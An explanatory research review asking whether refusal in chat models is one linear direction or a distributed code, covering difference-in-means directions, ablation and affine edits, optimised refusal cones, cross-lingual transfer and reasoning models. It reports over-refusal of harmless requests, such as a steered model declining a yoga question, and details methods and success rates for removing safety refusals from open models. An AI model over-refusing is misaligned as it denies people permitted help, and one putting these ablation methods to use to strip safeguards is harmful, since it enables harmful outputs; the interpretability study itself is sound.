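# Is refusal in language models a single linear feature or an entangled population code?

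## What does it mean for a model to store a behaviour as a direction?

A language model is a neural network that generates text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. A chat model is a language model that its developers have trained further to follow instructions and hold conversations. Part of that training teaches the model to decline some requests, which researchers call refusal. In open models, whose internal numbers anyone can inspect, researchers can switch refusal on or off by editing those numbers while the model runs, without changing the prompt. They disagree about whether the edit acts on a single quantity that represents only refusal, or on one part of a code that also represents the topic of the request and the harm it could do.

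A false refusal, also called over-refusal, is a refusal of a harmless request. In *Refuse without Refusal*, Kim and Kim (2026) fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, on typical safety examples, and the model then declined to explain how to blow up a house or a balloon. *XSTest* (2023), a test suite of safe questions that look like unsafe ones, attributes such mistakes to "lexical overfitting", an over-sensitivity to certain words. Kim and Kim found that the wording of the training replies was part of the cause. The model answered 39 per cent of the safe XSTest questions when those replies opened with a stock apology and then gave a reason, and 71 per cent when they gave only the reason. Its compliance with harmful requests stayed at 2 per cent on one set but rose from 2 to 6 per cent on another.

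Commercial systems have reduced over-refusal. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, reports very low rates of it for Mythos 5 and Fable 5 on prompts about its usage policy, user wellbeing and bias. Separate classifiers also screen traffic and block some requests, and Anthropic expects those around Fable 5.1 to keep blocking some benign uses. The dispute over how models store refusal concerns only the model's own refusals, not these blocks.

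### Activations and projections

Chat models are transformers, networks built as a stack of layers. For every token, the network holds a list of numbers, often several thousand of them, which it updates from layer to layer. The list at one layer is the token's activation. It starts as an embedding, a learned list for the token on its own. Each layer then makes two additions: an attention output, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and the output of a small network called an MLP, which works on one token at a time. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, set this out in two equations which, without their indices, are:

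x̃ = x + Attn(x and the activations of earlier tokens)

x(next layer) = x̃ + MLP(x̃)

This running total is called the residual stream. Layers add to it instead of overwriting it, so a quantity added early can stay there until a later layer uses it. *Talking Heads* traces an example in GPT-2, where a three-dimensional part of the activation carries information between layers. After the last layer, the model turns the final activation into a probability for each possible next token.

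A list of three numbers is a point in ordinary space, and a list of four thousand is a point in a space of four thousand dimensions. A direction in that space is a vector r of length one. Its strength on an input is the projection of the activation x onto it, which one gets by multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up:

r·x = r₁x₁ + r₂x₂ + r₃x₃ + …

For x = (2, 1, 3) and r = (0.6, 0.8, 0), the projection is 1.2 + 0.8 + 0 = 2.

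In the plainest sense, a model stores a behaviour as a direction if the projection of its activations onto one fixed vector r predicts whether the behaviour will occur, and if changing that projection changes the behaviour. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) explains that the individual coordinates of a residual stream are not special. One could apply an invertible transformation to the activations, undo it in the weights that follow, and have a model with identical behaviour but different coordinates. If meaning has a simple location, it is therefore more likely to lie along a direction that combines several coordinates than in a single coordinate.

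### Estimating a direction and editing it

The usual estimate is the difference in means. Researchers run the model on a set of harmful prompts and a set of harmless ones, average the activations in each set at the same layer and token position, and subtract:

d = (mean activation on harmful prompts) − (mean activation on harmless prompts)

r = d / ‖d‖, where ‖d‖ is the length of d

If the harmful prompts average (5, 4, 1) and the harmless ones (2, 0, 1), then d is (3, 4, 0), its length is 5, and r is (0.6, 0.8, 0), as in the example above. Averaging cancels random variation within each set but keeps every systematic difference between the sets, including unintended ones.

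Steering adds a multiple α of the direction to the activation:

x′ = x + αr

With α = 5, the point (2, 1, 3) moves to (5, 5, 3) and its projection rises from 2 to 7. Directional ablation removes the component along r:

x′ = x − (r·x)r

After ablation, the same point becomes (2, 1, 3) − 2 × (0.6, 0.8, 0) = (0.8, −0.6, 3), which has no component along r. Arditi and colleagues steer at one layer but ablate at every layer and every token, so that later layers cannot restore the component. Steering tests whether adding the direction is enough to produce a behaviour, while ablation tests whether the behaviour depends on it.

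Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, argue that these two tests treat the direction as two different mathematical objects. Arditi and colleagues steer by adding d at its full length, so its size and sign both matter. They ablate along the line through r, so neither the size nor the sign of r matters. Replacing r with −r therefore reverses the effect of steering but does not change ablation. Yao and colleagues accept that both operations are well defined, but object that success with each is counted as evidence for one "refusal direction" without an argument that the two successes concern the same object.

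Both edits can also disturb other features. Suppose the model stores some second feature along s = (1, 0, 0). Its strength on the original point is 2. After ablating r it is 0.8, and after steering by 5 it is 5, although nobody touched s on purpose. For ablation the general rule is

s·x′ = s·x − (r·x)(r·s)

so the damage grows with the overlap r·s, here 0.6, and vanishes when the two directions are perpendicular. This is the simplest form of entanglement, the case in which intervening on one feature also changes another. In a real model there is a further route to it, since later layers compute on the edited activation and can pass the disturbance on.

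### The linear representation hypothesis

The idea that a model stores a behaviour as a direction rests on the linear representation hypothesis, which says that networks represent features of their input as directions in activation space. Elhage and colleagues split the hypothesis into two properties. An activation should decompose into features that make sense independently of one another, and each feature should have its own direction. The activation is then a weighted sum, x = f₁w₁ + f₂w₂ + …, where each f is a feature's strength and each w is its direction. In a classic example that predates chat models, "king" minus "man" plus "woman" lands near "queen" in some word embeddings. *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models* (Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues, 2024) shows that, in a simplified model of next-token prediction, the training objective and gradient descent,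 the procedure that adjusts the weights, together favour linear representations. This argument covers only the last layer, as *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) points out, but experiments on refusal edit layers throughout the network.

Researchers use the hypothesis to make claims of different strengths. Lee and colleagues distinguish a strong version, that all features are directions, from a weak one, that some are. Counterexamples have refuted the strong version, while the weak one is almost impossible to refute. Lee and colleagues argue that a claim of linearity is definite only when it specifies the model, layer, dataset and definition of the feature. Their best illustration is a small network that other researchers trained on records of the board game Othello. Linear probes, which are linear functions fitted to predict a property from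 activations, told black discs from white with only 62 to 75 per cent accuracy. When the researchers fitted probes to tell "my disc" from "your disc" instead, accuracy reached 99 per cent. The network did represent the discs linearly, but by player rather than by colour. "Refusal" is also a human label, and a model may compute a slightly different variable.

A feature can also need more than one direction and still occupy a flat subspace. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, found the days of the week arranged in a circle, in calendar order, inside GPT-2 and Mistral 7B. They call a feature irreducible if no rotation splits it into statistically independent parts or into parts that never occur together, and the weekday circle nearly meets that standard. They also interpreted the circle as representing time continuously. Gupta,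 Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, re-examined that interpretation in three models. When they steered the activation around the circle at an early layer of Llama-3.1-8B, the output changed little near each day and a great deal between days. Naming an hour moved the activation by at most 6.3 degrees along the circle, while neighbouring days lie 44 to 60 degrees apart, and irrelevant phrases such as "very rainy" moved it about as far. The days do lie on a circle, but the model seems to use only seven places on it. Any surface that researchers fit through a handful of measured directions may likewise include points the model doesn't use.

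### Superposition and sparse autoencoders

A space of n dimensions has room for only n mutually perpendicular directions, but ordinary text involves far more features than a layer has dimensions. Superposition means storing more features than there are dimensions, along directions that overlap. Elhage and colleagues demonstrated it in toy networks with five features and only two dimensions to represent them. When the features were usually active, the network represented only the two most important, each in its own dimension. When each feature was absent 80 per cent of the time, the network represented four, as two pairs pointing in opposite directions. At 90 per cent, it represented all five, with their directions pointing to the corners of a pentagon. Because the directions overlap, a projection onto one feature's direction also picks up any overlapping features that are active, which is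 called interference.

*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives a small example in which two rare on-off features share a single number, h = f₁ − f₂. A value of 1 means only the first feature is on, −1 means only the second is on, and 0 means neither or, occasionally, both. A readout that can treat positive and negative values separately makes errors only when both features are on. The best purely linear readout never explains more than half the variance of either feature. A poor score from a linear probe is therefore weak evidence that the information is missing.

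In *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026) study how wide a layer must be to store m features when at most k are active at once. They prove that a width that grows as k² log m is enough to read out every feature linearly, and that one cannot do much better. Nonlinear readouts need a width of only about k log(m/k). Both widths grow only logarithmically with m, so a layer can store an enormous number of features. They also show that the vector that writes a feature into the activation can differ from the vector that reads it out. For example, if "cat" is written along (1, 0) and "happy" along (0.6, 0.8), the two directions overlap, but the readout (1, −0.75) still recovers "cat" perfectly and ignores "happy". Similarly, the direction that best predicts refusal may differ from the one that best causes it.

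Superposition, in which feature directions overlap, is easy to confuse with a case where neurons respond to several features but the directions are perpendicular. If two features lie on perpendicular directions and the coordinates are rotated by 45 degrees, every neuron responds to both features. Shi and colleagues stress that the directions are still perpendicular, so one can edit either feature without changing the other. Neuroscientists call a single neuron's response to a combination of variables mixed selectivity, and it does not by itself show whether the underlying directions overlap.

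To look for the directions without deciding in advance what they stand for, researchers train sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder rewrites an activation x as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary:

z = σ(Ux + b), x̂ = Dz + c

The first step turns the activation into a long list z of coefficients, called latents, and σ sets most of them to zero. The second multiplies each remaining latent by its direction, a column of D, and adds the results. Training adjusts U, D and the offsets b and c so that x̂ matches x while few latents are active. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) reports latents that are easier to interpret than the directions found by comparable methods, and proposes using them to pinpoint the features responsible for a behaviour. Dictionaries have since grown to 16 million latents for GPT-4 and 34 million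 for Claude 3 Sonnet, though about 12 million of the latter ever activate. Shi and colleagues warn against treating such figures as counts of a model's features, since a dictionary can split one feature across several latents. They also cite a control in which autoencoders whose directions barely moved from their random starting values scored close to fully trained ones on several standard evaluations.

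### Counting dimensions

How many dimensions does a set of activations fill? Strictly speaking, nearly all of them, since a trace of noise in every direction is enough. The participation ratio gives a softer count. Take the variances λ of the cloud of activations along its principal axes (the perpendicular axes that capture the most variance, then the next most, and so on) and compute

PR = (Σλ)² / Σλ²

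The ratio is 1 when all the variance lies along one axis and 4 when it is spread equally over four axes. Variances of 4, 4, 1 and 1 give 10² / (16 + 16 + 1 + 1) = 100/34, or about 2.9. *Reduced rank regression for neural communication* (2025), a tutorial for neuroscientists, describes a signal between neural populations that formally has ten dimensions but effectively has close to two.

Small samples bias the measure downwards. *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples* (Chun, Canatar and colleagues, 2025) derives an approximate law for large samples, in which the reciprocal of the measured ratio is 1/P + 1/Q + 1/PR, where P is the number of inputs, Q is the number of recorded neurons and PR is the true ratio. Researchers can record every neuron in a language model, so the 1/Q term drops out. With 128 prompts, the number Arditi and colleagues averaged for each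 class, a cloud with a true ratio of 100 would have a measured ratio of about 56.

The participation ratio has a second limitation, which more data does not fix. It weights directions by variance, but a high-variance direction may have very little effect on the model's output. Shi and colleagues describe a sparse autoencoder that used 593 latents for the neighbourhood of one such direction, although scrambling the model's values along it barely changed the output.

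### What the dispute is about

Much of the argument over refusal runs together three questions whose answers can come apart.

Steering can control refusal along far more directions than the number of dimensions the model uses to produce it. Suppose later layers begin a refusal whenever the activation's projection onto some vector b passes a threshold. Adding αv to the activation shifts that projection by α(b·v), so any direction v with a positive overlap with b will trigger refusal if α is large enough. Thousands of linearly independent directions would then control refusal, even though the mechanism uses only one dimension.

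The number of dimensions a model uses to represent refusal depends on its unedited activations and on which parts of them later layers respond to. This number can be larger than the number needed to control refusal. For example, a model might represent weapons, fraud and invasions of privacy separately, then combine them on a common direction some layers later. Ablating that one direction would stop every kind of refusal, despite the separate representations in earlier layers. Finding a dimension by probing does not show that the model uses it, since, as Shi and colleagues note, many properties are linearly readable even in randomly initialised networks.

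Whether refusal shares its dimensions with other features is independent of both counts. A single refusal direction can overlap heavily with the direction for violent subject matter, and a ten-dimensional refusal subspace can be perpendicular to every other feature in the model. Anyone who wants to remove one behaviour without disturbing others most needs to know about this overlap.

The proposed accounts of refusal differ in which of these questions they address. Arditi and colleagues hold that one direction mediates refusal, because erasing it stops refusals and adding it causes them. Others hold that many directions can control refusal and that they form a refusal cone, the set of all non-negative combinations of several basis directions that each control refusal. Others argue that refusals made for different reasons have different directions. Some researchers separate the refusal direction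 from a harmfulness direction, which tracks whether the model represents a request as harmful, regardless of its reply. On the population-code view, refusal is a pattern across many units that also encode harm and topic, and no direction encodes only refusal. Several of these accounts are compatible. For example, a single direction could be enough to control refusal and also carry information about the subject of the request.

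## What is the evidence that one direction controls refusal?

Arditi and colleagues based their claim that one direction controls refusal on 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters, from five families: Qwen, Yi, Gemma, Llama-2 and Llama-3. Developers trained some of the models to refuse using example replies, and others using comparisons between better and worse replies. A result that holds in all 13 models is unlikely to be specific to one company's training.

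### The original experiment

For each model, the researchers recorded activations on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions at the template tokens, the markers that separate the user's message from the model's reply. These tokens are the same for every prompt, but attention brings information from the request into their activations just before the reply begins. The researchers computed a difference in means for each combination of layer and template token, so a model with 32 layers and five template tokens has 160 candidate directions.

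The researchers then tested each candidate on a validation set of another 32 harmful and 32 harmless instructions. They chose the one that best stopped refusals when ablated, among those that also caused refusals when added and had little effect on the model's other behaviour. Because they searched for a direction with these effects, their success shows that at least one exists, but not how many other candidates would also have qualified. They ran the final tests on new prompts, so a direction that worked only on the validation set would have failed.

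In the first test, the unedited models refused nearly all of 100 harmful requests. When the researchers ablated the direction at every layer and token, the models refused less often and gave harmful answers. The researchers scored each reply twice, once by searching for stock phrases such as "I'm sorry" and once with a separate model that classifies text as safe or unsafe. A reply without an apology might still be incoherent or harmless, so the phrase search alone could have overstated the effect.

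The second test used 100 harmless instructions, which the models normally follow. Adding the difference in means at a single layer made the models refuse these too. With this change, Gemma 7B refused to list three benefits of yoga, with the explanation that yoga "can be dangerous and potentially harmful".

The ablation was much less effective when the Llama-2 models were given their system prompt, a set of standing instructions that precedes the conversation and, for these models, contains explicit safety guidelines. With the prompt, an equivalent form of the ablation got past refusal on only 4 to 23 per cent of 159 harmful requests, depending on which of the three models was tested, compared with 61 to 80 per cent without the prompt. The system prompt made little difference in the Qwen models. Further analysis suggested that the wording of the Llama-2 prompt was not the whole explanation.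 The Llama-2 models could still refuse most requests with no component along the direction, so the direction was not necessary for refusal under those conditions.

### What "necessary and sufficient" means here

Arditi and colleagues describe the direction as "both necessary and sufficient" for refusal, in a weaker sense than in logic. It is necessary in that the models mostly stopped refusing the tested requests once the component along it was removed. It is sufficient in that adding enough of it triggers refusal when the rest of the network is working as usual. Neither result shows that the direction is the only one. If refusal required two components together, ablating either would stop it, so each would count as necessary. Many directions can also be sufficient even when the mechanism uses only one, as in the threshold example above.

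The tests also do not identify what the direction represents. Suppose it carries the model's estimate of danger, and later layers refuse when that estimate is high. Ablating the direction would then stop refusals by making dangerous requests look safe, and adding it would cause refusals by making yoga look dangerous, which matches the reason stated in Gemma's refusal. Arditi and colleagues use "refusal direction" as a functional label and warn that the direction could stand for "harm" or "danger" or have no simple meaning. They regard their paper as an "existence proof" more than a careful study of how to extract such a direction.

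In *COSMIC*, Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2025) instructed six models to refuse everything, then computed the difference in mean activations between harmful and harmless prompts as usual. Their method chooses among candidate directions by comparing activations, without examining the model's replies. Since the models were now refusing both sets of prompts, the two averages should have differed in harm but not in refusal. After the resulting direction was ablated in Llama-3.1-8B and the instruction removed, the model still gave harmful answers to 84 per cent of harmful requests. In Qwen2.5-72B the figure was only 17 per cent, compared with 89 per cent for a direction computed from ordinary prompts. The same procedure may therefore pick up something closer to harm in one model and closer to refusal in another.

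### The choice of zero

Ablation sets the projection onto r to zero, which makes sense only if zero means that the feature is absent. Marshall, Scherlis and Belrose (2024), in *Refusal in LLMs Is an Affine Function*, argue that this assumption often fails because activations tend to lie far from the origin and the average projection on harmless prompts need not be zero. They propose treating refusal as an affine function of the activation, which is a linear function plus a constant, and they set the constant so that the average projection on harmless prompts counts as neutral.

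In the earlier example, harmful prompts average (5, 4, 1), harmless prompts average (2, 0, 1), and r is (0.6, 0.8, 0), so the average projections onto r are 6.2 and 1.2. Ablation moves every prompt's projection to 0, slightly below the harmless average. The mismatch would be much larger if the average projections were 45 and 40. Ablation would then shift a typical harmless prompt by 40, eight times the gap between the two averages, and later layers might receive an activation unlike any that occurred in training.

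Writing m for the mean harmless activation, the corrected edit is

x′ = x − (r·x)r + (r·m)r

which sets every projection to r·m. In the example, (2, 1, 3) becomes (1.52, 0.36, 3), whose projection is 1.2. To steer, Marshall and colleagues then add a multiple of the full difference in means, d:

x′ = x − (r·x)r + (r·m)r + αd

Setting α to 0 replaces each prompt's projection with the harmless average, and setting it to 1 replaces it with the harmful average, whatever the original projection was. Ordinary steering adds the same amount to every prompt's projection, so a harmful request that starts with a higher projection than a harmless one still ends with a higher one.

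Marshall and colleagues tried the affine edit on ten open models. Its advantage over ablation was clearest in an RWKV model, a recurrent network. Ablation made the model output nonsense, while the affine edit made it answer a harmful request in fluent text. In Llama 3 8B, the affine edit made refusal depend mostly on α and much less on whether the prompt was harmful, but some difference between harmful and harmless prompts remained. The edit fixes the projection of every token at one layer, and no information can bypass that layer, so if refusal depended only on the projection, both kinds of prompt would have the same refusal rate at every α. The remaining difference means that either some other part of the activation also contributes or the estimated direction is slightly wrong.

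Ablation works better in some models and the affine edit in others. Siu and colleagues compared the two by counting how many of 512 harmful requests received a harmful answer. With directions computed from ordinary prompts, Qwen2.5-72B gave harmful answers to 89 per cent of requests under ablation and 57 per cent under the affine edit. In Gemma-2-9B, the rates were 46 per cent under ablation and 78 per cent under the affine edit. Gemma-2-27B gave no harmful answers under ablation and gave them to 53 per cent of requests under the affine edit, a rate that Siu and colleagues do not count as removing refusal. The comparison does not isolate the effect of setting the component to zero, because the study applied ablation at every layer and the affine edit at only one.

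The same researchers also used steering to restore refusal in models that rarely refused. A coefficient of 1 lowered the rate of harmful answers by 10 to 20 per cent, but larger coefficients had erratic effects. In a Gemma-2-9B model whose refusal they had removed, coefficients of 2 and 3 led to more harmful answers than no steering. Neither a linear nor an affine account predicts this. Siu and colleagues suggest that refusal may have a more complicated shape in such models, or that the difference in means is a poor estimate of the direction there. A large coefficient could also push the activation outside the range in which either account is a good approximation.

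### Transfer across languages

The refusal direction computed from English prompts also works in other languages, which suggests that it does not encode English wording. In *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) translated Arditi and colleagues' prompts into 13 languages. Ablating the English direction raised compliance with harmful requests in every language, in models from the Yi, Qwen2.5, Llama-3 and Gemma-2 families. Directions computed from German, Chinese or Thai prompts worked too. In the three models tested this way, compliance approached or exceeded 90 per cent in every language in which the models normally refuse. The directions for different languages were also roughly parallel.

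This is good evidence that the direction does not represent only particular words. It could still represent subject matter, because a translated prompt keeps its topic.

Refusal is less reliable in some languages than in others, even when they share a refusal direction. In Llama-3.1-8B, the activations of harmful and harmless prompts form clearly separate clusters in English but overlap more in German, Thai and Chinese. Harmful requests that the model answers lie between the two clusters. Wang and colleagues infer that the refusal direction is present in those languages, but that the model separates harmful from harmless requests too weakly to use it consistently.

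Yoruba was the exception. Three models complied with 57 to 83 per cent of harmful requests in Yoruba even without an edit. Adding the English refusal direction to Gemma-2-9B reduced compliance to zero in most languages, but only from 58 to 28 per cent in Yoruba.

Ivanova (2026), in *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?*, extended the experiment to Belarusian, Bashkir and Tajik, using Qwen2.5-14B. The unedited model complied with 25 per cent of harmful requests in Belarusian, 88 per cent in Bashkir and 92 per cent in Tajik. After ablation, a compliance rate of 90 per cent would be a large change in Belarusian and almost none in Bashkir. Ivanova therefore measured the share of the remaining refusals that ablation removed:

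Δ = (c after − c before) / (1 − c before)

where c is the compliance rate. If compliance rises from 0.88 to 0.94, Δ is 0.5, because half of the remaining refusals have gone.

By this measure, ablating the English direction removed more than half of the remaining refusals in each of the three languages. Ablating the Belarusian direction raised compliance in English to 93 per cent, but ablating the Bashkir and Tajik directions left it at 6 and 33 per cent. Neither of these two directions reduced refusals even in its own language. Δ was 0 for Tajik and −1.30 for Bashkir, where refusals became more common.

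Ivanova concludes that when the model rarely refuses in a language, the direction computed from that language is too weak or noisy to control refusal in any language. We would expect this if the languages share a refusal mechanism but researchers can estimate it only from data that contain refusals. When refusals are rare, the difference between the harmful and harmless averages consists mostly of something else. The failure of the Bashkir direction is then evidence of a bad estimate rather than a separate refusal mechanism for Bashkir. The shared mechanism also seems weaker in these languages, since adding the English direction reduced compliance only to 41 per cent in Bashkir and 43 per cent in Tajik.

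### How far refusal falls in newer models

Two papers report refusal rates before and after removing one direction. Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, tested three ordinary transformers. Azizi, Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues (2026), in *Running Fewer Loops Removes Refusal Behaviour in Recurrent-Depth Language Models*, tested three Ouro models, which pass their activations through the same block of layers several times. Each pass is called a loop, and Ouro models normally make four. The versions labelled "Thinking" received extra reasoning training.

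| Model | Source | Harmful requests refused before | Harmful requests refused after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Reblitz-Richardson | 100% | 0% |
| OLMo-3-7B | Reblitz-Richardson | 57.5% | 0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Reblitz-Richardson | 90% | 47.5% |
| Ouro-1.4B | Azizi and colleagues | 95% | 13% |
| Ouro-1.4B-Thinking | Azizi and colleagues | 98% | 75% |
| Ouro-2.6B-Thinking | Azizi and colleagues | 95% | 89% |

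Azizi and colleagues conclude that refusal at the full four loops depends on this one direction. That fits Ouro-1.4B, but Ouro-2.6B-Thinking kept nearly all of its refusals. With only one loop, harmful and harmless requests are almost as easy to tell apart from the activations as at full depth, but the gap between their refusal rates is much smaller. The researchers tried to restore that gap by adding the direction, again with mixed results. In Ouro-1.4B-Thinking, refusals of harmful requests rose from 32 to 91 per cent, and refusals of harmless ones from 49 to 69 per cent. A random direction of the same length did not have this selective effect. In the other two models, adding the refusal direction raised both rates by similar amounts, so the models refused more often without getting better at choosing what to refuse.

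Two other groups have tested Llama-3.1-8B, which makes its result easier to interpret. Siu and colleagues obtained harmful answers to 63 per cent of harmful requests after ablation, and Wang and colleagues report compliance near or above 90 per cent. The groups differed in their prompts, their definitions of success and how many layers they edited. Reblitz-Richardson removed the direction only from what a single layer adds to the residual stream, so other layers could still supply it, whereas Wang and colleagues ablated it at every layer. The remaining refusals in the table are therefore weak evidence that Llama-3.1-8B uses a second direction.

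Applying the edit differently can reverse its effect. In the table, OLMo-3-7B stopped refusing altogether. But when Reblitz-Richardson set the projection onto the refusal direction to zero in the residual stream after one layer, refusals rose from 62 to 78 out of 100 harmful requests. The model refused 33 requests it had previously answered and answered 17 it had previously refused. Five random directions changed no decisions, so the refusal direction does affect the outcome. The affine account may explain the rise, since a projection of zero may not be neutral at that layer. It would not explain why some requests switched to refusal and others to an answer, which suggests that other information in the activation also mattered.

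### Models that reason before they answer

An ordinary chat model has to decide whether to refuse by the time it writes the first words of its reply. A reasoning model first writes out its reasoning in a chain of thought, so its decision can depend on that text as well as on its activations at the end of the prompt.

Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025), in *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, measured how much the chain of thought affects refusal in four open reasoning models. For each of 1,946 prompts, they sampled five chains of thought, then five answers from each chain. Answers that shared a chain of thought agreed much more than answers that shared only the prompt, so refusal is not always determined before reasoning begins. Ablating a refusal direction increased compliance with harmful requests in all four models, but less reliably than in ordinary chat models and with some loss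 of other abilities.

Yang, Meier and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond a Single Direction*, separated the effect of steering the activations from the effect of the chain-of-thought text. They used DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a Llama model that DeepSeek trained on the output of its larger reasoning model R1, and 100 harmful requests that it normally refuses. When they steered the model away from refusal but kept its original chain of thought, it complied with 39 of the requests. It complied with 70 when steered with no chain of thought, and with 94 when it wrote a new chain of thought under steering. When they kept the new chains of thought but turned the steering off, the model still complied with 48.

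One direction can thus control refusal almost completely in this model, but only if the model can rewrite its reasoning. The original reasoning counteracts the edit, much as the system prompt did in Llama-2. An experiment that held that text fixed would make the direction look fairly weak, even though it strongly affects what the model writes.

GPT-OSS-20B, an open reasoning model from OpenAI, is the hardest case for the single-direction claim. Reblitz-Richardson found that ablating a direction estimated at the end of the prompt turned only 4 per cent of refusals into coherent compliance, and ablating one from the end of the chain of thought turned none. Ablating a third direction, averaged over the whole chain of thought, removed 88 per cent of refusals, but only by making the output incoherent. Yamaguchi and colleagues, however, found that ablation raised this model's compliance, so the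 two papers differ on the size of the effect. Unlike the other three models in Yamaguchi's study, GPT-OSS-20B learned to reason explicitly about safety policies in its chain of thought, which may make its refusals less dependent on any one direction. A suitable direction may still exist, but nobody has yet shown one that removes refusal from this model as cleanly as in the chat models of 2024.

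## How many different directions can control refusal?

Arditi and colleagues chose their direction from a short list of candidates, each a difference between mean activations, so their search could not find a direction that controls refusal but isn't such a difference. Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) searched the whole activation space in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*. In seven open chat models from the Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama-3 families, they found many directions that control refusal. They concluded that several independent mechanisms drive refusal, which is a stronger claim than that several directions can control it.

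### Optimising a direction

Wollschläger and colleagues first set two requirements for a refusal direction. The first, monotonic scaling, is that adding more of the direction to the activations makes the model more likely to refuse. The second, surgical ablation, is that ablating the direction makes the model answer harmful requests it used to refuse, without changing its behaviour on harmless requests.

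They then turned these requirements into a quantity to minimise. The method starts from a random vector r and leaves the model's weights alone. At each step it calculates how a small change in each entry of r would alter the total loss, moves r so as to lower the loss, and rescales r to length one. The total is a weighted sum of three losses:

L = w₁L(ablation) + w₂L(addition) + w₃L(retain)

The ablation loss uses harmful prompts. It is low when the model, with r ablated, gives high probability to the words of an answer. The addition loss uses harmless prompts and is low when the model, with r added, gives high probability to the words of a refusal. The retain loss protects ordinary behaviour. It takes the next-token probabilities p of the unedited model on harmless prompts and compares them with the probabilities q of the ablated model, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

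KL = Σ p log(p/q)

The divergence is zero when the unedited and ablated models give the same probabilities, and it grows as their probabilities move apart. If the unedited model gives two possible tokens probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and the ablated model gives them 0.5 each, the divergence is about 0.37. Without the retain loss, the search could find a vector whose removal stops refusals but also changes how the model answers other prompts.

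A low ablation loss does not guarantee a low addition loss, or the reverse. When the researchers trained a direction for Llama 3 8B without the ablation loss, ablating it succeeded on only about 20 per cent of harmful requests, compared with over 80 per cent when both losses had substantial weight. A direction that causes refusal well when added can therefore be poor at stopping it when ablated, which supports Yao and colleagues' complaint that the two tests need separate arguments.

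Under ablation, the optimised directions worked about as well as the difference in means, with success rates of about 80 per cent in Llama 3 8B and 76 per cent in Qwen2.5-14B. The researchers also tried subtracting each direction at a single layer, an edit that the optimisation had not targeted. The optimised direction did better than the difference in means in Qwen2.5-14B (76 per cent against 67) and slightly worse in Gemma 2 2B (70 against 71). It also disturbed the models' other abilities less. In Qwen2.5-7B, only one of the candidate differences in means passed Arditi and colleagues' selection criteria, but finding few candidates by averaging does not mean that few directions would work.

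The search still depended on the older direction for its targets. The researchers generated these example answers and refusals by ablating and adding the difference in means, so optimisation pushed every new direction towards reproducing the effects of the old one. Wollschläger and colleagues list this as a limitation, since shared targets may hide mechanisms that are more distinct.

### Refusal cones

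One optimised direction could be just a better estimate of the direction that Arditi and colleagues found. Wollschläger and colleagues therefore looked for whole regions of activation space in which every direction meets both requirements. They started from N perpendicular vectors of length one, b₁ to b_N, and defined a refusal cone as the set of their non-negative combinations:

r = λ₁b₁ + λ₂b₂ + … + λ_N b_N, with every λ ≥ 0 and at least one λ > 0

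With two basis vectors, the cone is a quarter of a plane, and with three, it is shaped like the corner of a room. Finding a cone is harder than finding N separate directions because every mixture of the basis vectors must also control refusal.

The coefficients must be non-negative because a negative one reverses a basis vector's effect. If adding b₁ makes refusal more likely, adding −b₁ makes it less likely, and a mixture of opposite signs may have no effect. Suppose the basis vectors are (1, 0) and (0, 1), and later layers produce a refusal when an activation's projection onto (0.6, 0.8) is high. Adding the first vector raises that projection by 0.6, and adding the second raises it by 0.8. The mixture (0.8, 0.6) raises it by 0.96, but adding or ablating (0.8, −0.6) leaves it unchanged. In this example, every direction in the quarter-plane between the basis vectors controls refusal, but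 not every direction in the full plane does.

To train a cone, the researchers repeatedly drew random directions from inside it, averaged the three losses over those directions and over the basis vectors, adjusted the basis vectors, and made them perpendicular to each other again. They included the basis vectors because these form the edges of the cone, where performance tends to fail first.

They tested each finished cone by sampling 256 directions from it, ablating each one, and recording how often the model then answered harmful requests. By this measure, they found cones of up to five dimensions in every model they tested, though the worst directions in a cone became weaker as its dimension grew. In Gemma 2 2B the decline was steep at five dimensions, and the researchers suggest that this model supports no more than four. When training produced no basis in which every vector worked, they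 kept the basis whose sampled directions worked best, so a five-dimensional cone may include directions that have little effect.

Within the Qwen2.5 family, success rates fell less in larger models as the dimension rose. Wollschläger and colleagues suggest that larger models have more space for these directions, since an activation has 5,120 entries in the 14-billion-parameter model and 1,536 in the 1.5-billion one. The smaller model also started lower, with a success rate of only about 54 per cent for its single best direction, so its rate had less room to fall as directions were added.

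The sampled directions were more reliable for inducing refusal than for stopping it. Adding nearly any of them to the activations of Qwen2.5 models made the models refuse harmless prompts, even in cones where ablating many of them failed to stop refusal.

The researchers also tested whether different directions in a cone affect different prompts. They sampled several directions from the four-dimensional cone of Gemma 2 2B and kept the most effective one for each prompt. For comparison, they ablated one fixed direction, sampled the same number of random replies, and kept the best of those. Varying the direction succeeded more often than varying the reply when there were few samples, but the randomness of the replies mattered more when there were many. The advantage with few samples suggests that the directions are not interchangeable, though they could still belong to the same mechanism.

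### Representational independence

The basis vectors of a cone are perpendicular, so ablating b₁ at one layer does not change the projection onto b₂ at that layer. It can still change the projection onto b₂ at later layers. Suppose v and r are perpendicular and a later layer adds max(0, v·x) units of r to the activation x. An activation with projections of 3 onto v and 1 onto r leaves that layer with a projection of 4 onto r. Ablating v beforehand keeps the projection onto r at 1.

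Wollschläger and colleagues found such an effect in practice. They trained a refusal direction to be perpendicular to the difference in means. On 128 harmful prompts, they then measured each direction's cosine similarity with the activation at each layer, which is the projection divided by the activation's length. Ablating either direction weakened the other in later layers.

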